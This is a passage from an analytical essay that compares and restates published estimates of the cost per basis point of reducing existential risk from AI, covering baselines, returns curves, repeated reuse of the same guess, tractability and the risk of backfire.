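| Greaves and MacAskill | 10,000 | 100 | 39 | 110 |
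| Wiblin | 3.2 | 1 | 0.7 | 46 |
| 80,000 Hours | 300 | 300 | 62 | 170 |
| Post on AI safety careers | 1.2 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 7.6 |
| Rethink Priorities | 210 | 2,100 | 160 | 440 |
| **Spread in factors of ten** | **3.9** | **3.3** | **2.4** | **1.8** |

The highest estimate is about 8,300 times the lowest as published and 58 times the lowest after restatement. Measured in factors of ten, restating the estimates removes 55% of the spread, and four of the six then fall between $46 million and $190 million. Including company and government spending would raise every estimate except Sempere's roughly two- to fivefold.

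How much each step narrows the gap depends on the order in which the steps are applied. The common baseline narrows it by 0.6 orders of magnitude if applied first and by 1.7 if applied last. The Shapley value, used earlier to divide credit between contributors to a project, averages each step's contribution over all possible orders. By this measure, the common baseline narrows the gap by 1.1 orders of magnitude, the move from average to marginal figures by 0.7, and the adjustment to present effort by 0.3.

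Most of the apparent disagreement comes from framing only if "framing" includes the choice of baseline. If each source keeps its own baseline, the other two steps narrow the gap only from 3.9 orders of magnitude to 3.5. Greaves and MacAskill's $10 billion is so high because they deliberately chose a baseline of 0.1%. Replacing it with 10% makes the prices comparable, but gives someone who thinks the risk is 0.1% no reason to change their mind.

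The result also depends heavily on which estimates are in the table. Without Greaves and MacAskill, restating the estimates narrows the gap from 2.4 factors of ten to 1.8, a reduction of only about a quarter. Without the careers post, the gap narrows from 3.5 to 1.0, or by nearly three-quarters. Adding the letter's claim that 10% more spending removes 5% of the risk widens the final gap to 2.5. If Rethink Priorities' 0.6% is in percentage points after all, the final gap is 1.4.

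Single central figures also leave out much of the uncertainty. Sempere's range for the field's past work runs from $1.8 million to $1.25 billion, a factor of about 700. That is wider than the spread between the lowest and highest of the six restated estimates.

### Other baselines and other curves

The next table repeats the calculation with one assumption changed at a time.

| Assumption | Cheapest estimate | Dearest estimate | Spread in factors of ten |
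|---|---|---|---|
| 10% baseline, logarithmic returns | $7.6 million | $440 million | 1.8 |
| 1% baseline | $76 million | $4.4 billion | 1.8 |
| 25% baseline | $3 million | $190 million | 1.8 |
| 50% baseline | $1.5 million | $190 million | 2.1 |
| Every dollar achieves the same | $1 million | $2.1 billion | 3.3 |
| Total reduction grows with the square root of spending | $4.3 million | $840 million | 2.3 |
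| Each doubling removes half as much as the one before | $24 million | $30 billion | 3.1 |

The choice of common baseline changes the prices a great deal but hardly affects the gap between them, because five of the six estimates rise or fall together. Sempere's estimate does not change, so it becomes the most expensive at a 50% baseline, where the others remove five times as many basis points for the same money.

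The returns curve matters more. Of the four curves, the logarithmic one brings the estimates closest together, with less agreement under both flatter and steeper curves. With the steepest curve, Sempere's $27 million average becomes $30 billion for the next basis point, because the first few workers would have achieved nearly everything.

Under logarithmic returns, part of the agreement between the estimates comes from the shape of the curve and the choice of 1%, not from evidence about AI. Three of the six estimates give a sum that would remove 1% of the risk ($10 million, $1 billion and $3 billion). A logarithmic curve depends on the number of doublings, so sums that differ by a factor of 300 lead to prices that differ by a factor of less than four. The 1% is also the sort of round number people choose when they mean a small but worthwhile effect, so its appearance in three estimates is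 only weak evidence that they are right.

### One guess in several places

Several figures between $100 million and $1 billion per basis point come at least partly from Zhang's threshold. They include one person's private estimates, the charity evaluator's median, and the range of $125 to $1,250 per life saved.

The per-life version then appeared in a 2023 report by Laura Duffy of Rethink Priorities on whether existential risk work is worthwhile for the next few generations. The report models twelve hypothetical projects costing $100 million each. A footnote cites the $125 to $1,250 range as a result based on "rough-yet-commonly-assumed" estimates of risk reduction. Readers would not know from the report that the range began as a funding threshold.

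Similarly, in the discussion of the cross-cause model, a participant illustrated the effect of one dollar with a reduction in extinction risk of 2.17 × 10⁻¹³, or about $460 million per basis point. According to their footnote, the figure came from the median of the funding thresholds they had collected. Elsewhere, a commenter calculated that a proposal to improve powerful institutions would remove about one basis point per $1 billion, and noted that this was within the range of values in such a collection. But a cost estimate isn't more likely to be right because it is close to other people's thresholds.

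Zhang defended his range partly by arguing that others had reached similar numbers independently. Some may have, but the 2021 discussion was public, and at least one participant responded by disagreeing with his $100 million figure. If five figures repeat or react to the same guess, they should be treated as little more evidence than one.

Researchers use such ranges to decide which estimates are believable. Clatterbuck (2024), in *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, reports that researchers typically expect an effective project to remove 0.1 to 10 basis points of risk per $1 billion, or $100 million to $10 billion per basis point. Duffy treats 50 to 150 basis points per $1 billion as outside the researchers' range. Yet Sempere's mean benefit for past AI safety work is 136 basis points per $1 billion, and the careers post implies more than 800. Either the range leaves out some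 optimists or their averages are a poor guide to what a new project would achieve. Sempere's median, restated for the next dollar spent, is about five basis points per $1 billion, well inside the range, so at least some of the conflict comes from comparing averages with marginal figures.

### What the estimates still disagree about

Estimates of the baseline risk still differ widely. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit for leaders in existential risk and AI safety gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. That median is 250 times Greaves and MacAskill's cautious 0.1%. Switching between these two baselines changes the cost of a relative reduction by 2.4 orders of magnitude, more than the whole gap between the restated estimates. People who choose to work on these risks are likely to give higher numbers than most, so the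 survey is much weaker evidence about the risk itself than about what the field believes.

Once all the estimates use the same baseline, returns curve and present spending, the remaining differences in cost come from different views of tractability, meaning how much of the risk extra effort can remove. Readers can calculate from each estimate the share of AI risk that the next doubling of total effort would remove.

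| Estimate | Share of the risk removed by the next doubling |
|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities | 0.1% |
| Sempere | 0.24% |
| 80,000 Hours | 0.27% |
| Greaves and MacAskill | 0.4% |
| Wiblin | 1% |
| Post on AI safety careers | 6% |
| *The AI Belief-Consistency Letter* | 36% |

A commenter on another estimate of the value of AI safety careers considered 5–10% per doubling, close to the careers post's figure. Readers can debate these percentages more usefully than prices, because they don't first have to agree on what the field has spent.

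A reader objected that $8 billion ought to achieve more than the cross-cause model's 3% chance of success. A member of the team behind the model replied that the technical problems might be too hard for any amount of money to solve, or easy enough that somebody would probably solve them without the extra billions. If the difficulty was somewhere in between, governments and companies would still have to adopt the solution. The team member conceded that a few billion dollars would probably have some effect, though not necessarily a good one. An optimist could accept this and still think that problems of middling difficulty are much more likely than the model assumes.

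The restated prices describe an ordinary addition to the whole field, so the choice of project adds to the disagreement. Sempere considered using the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker that concentrates on AI, as a benchmark. He decided against it because the fund spent only about an hour on each grant and he thought its value might vary by a factor of 100 from year to year. He expected MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, to do at least as well as the field's average, because it selects strong applicants and gives them good mentors. Someone with good reason to judge a particular organisation this way should use a lower price than the field's, though how much lower would be another guess.

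Finally, the work may do harm. Duffy's model compares two projects that are identical except for how likely they are to backfire if they have any effect. In this example from Rethink Priorities, a project with a 10% chance of backfiring removes 3.2 basis points of risk per $1 billion on average, or about $310 million per basis point. Raising that chance to 45% lowers the average to 1.5 basis points per $1 billion, or about $670 million per basis point.

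Although the price only doubles, a donor's decision can change completely. Duffy found that, for a donor even slightly averse to making the world worse, every project with a 45% chance of backfiring was worse than doing nothing. This result holds even though the model favors existential risk work by assuming that every project helps on average.

The cross-cause model also allows for the possibility that a project does harm, and the average effect is hard to estimate. When Rethink Priorities included a long future in the model, the estimated value of a project switched between positive and negative from one set of 150,000 simulations to the next. The project made no difference in nearly all of the simulations, so a handful of cases determined the sign. The average stabilized only after billions of simulations.
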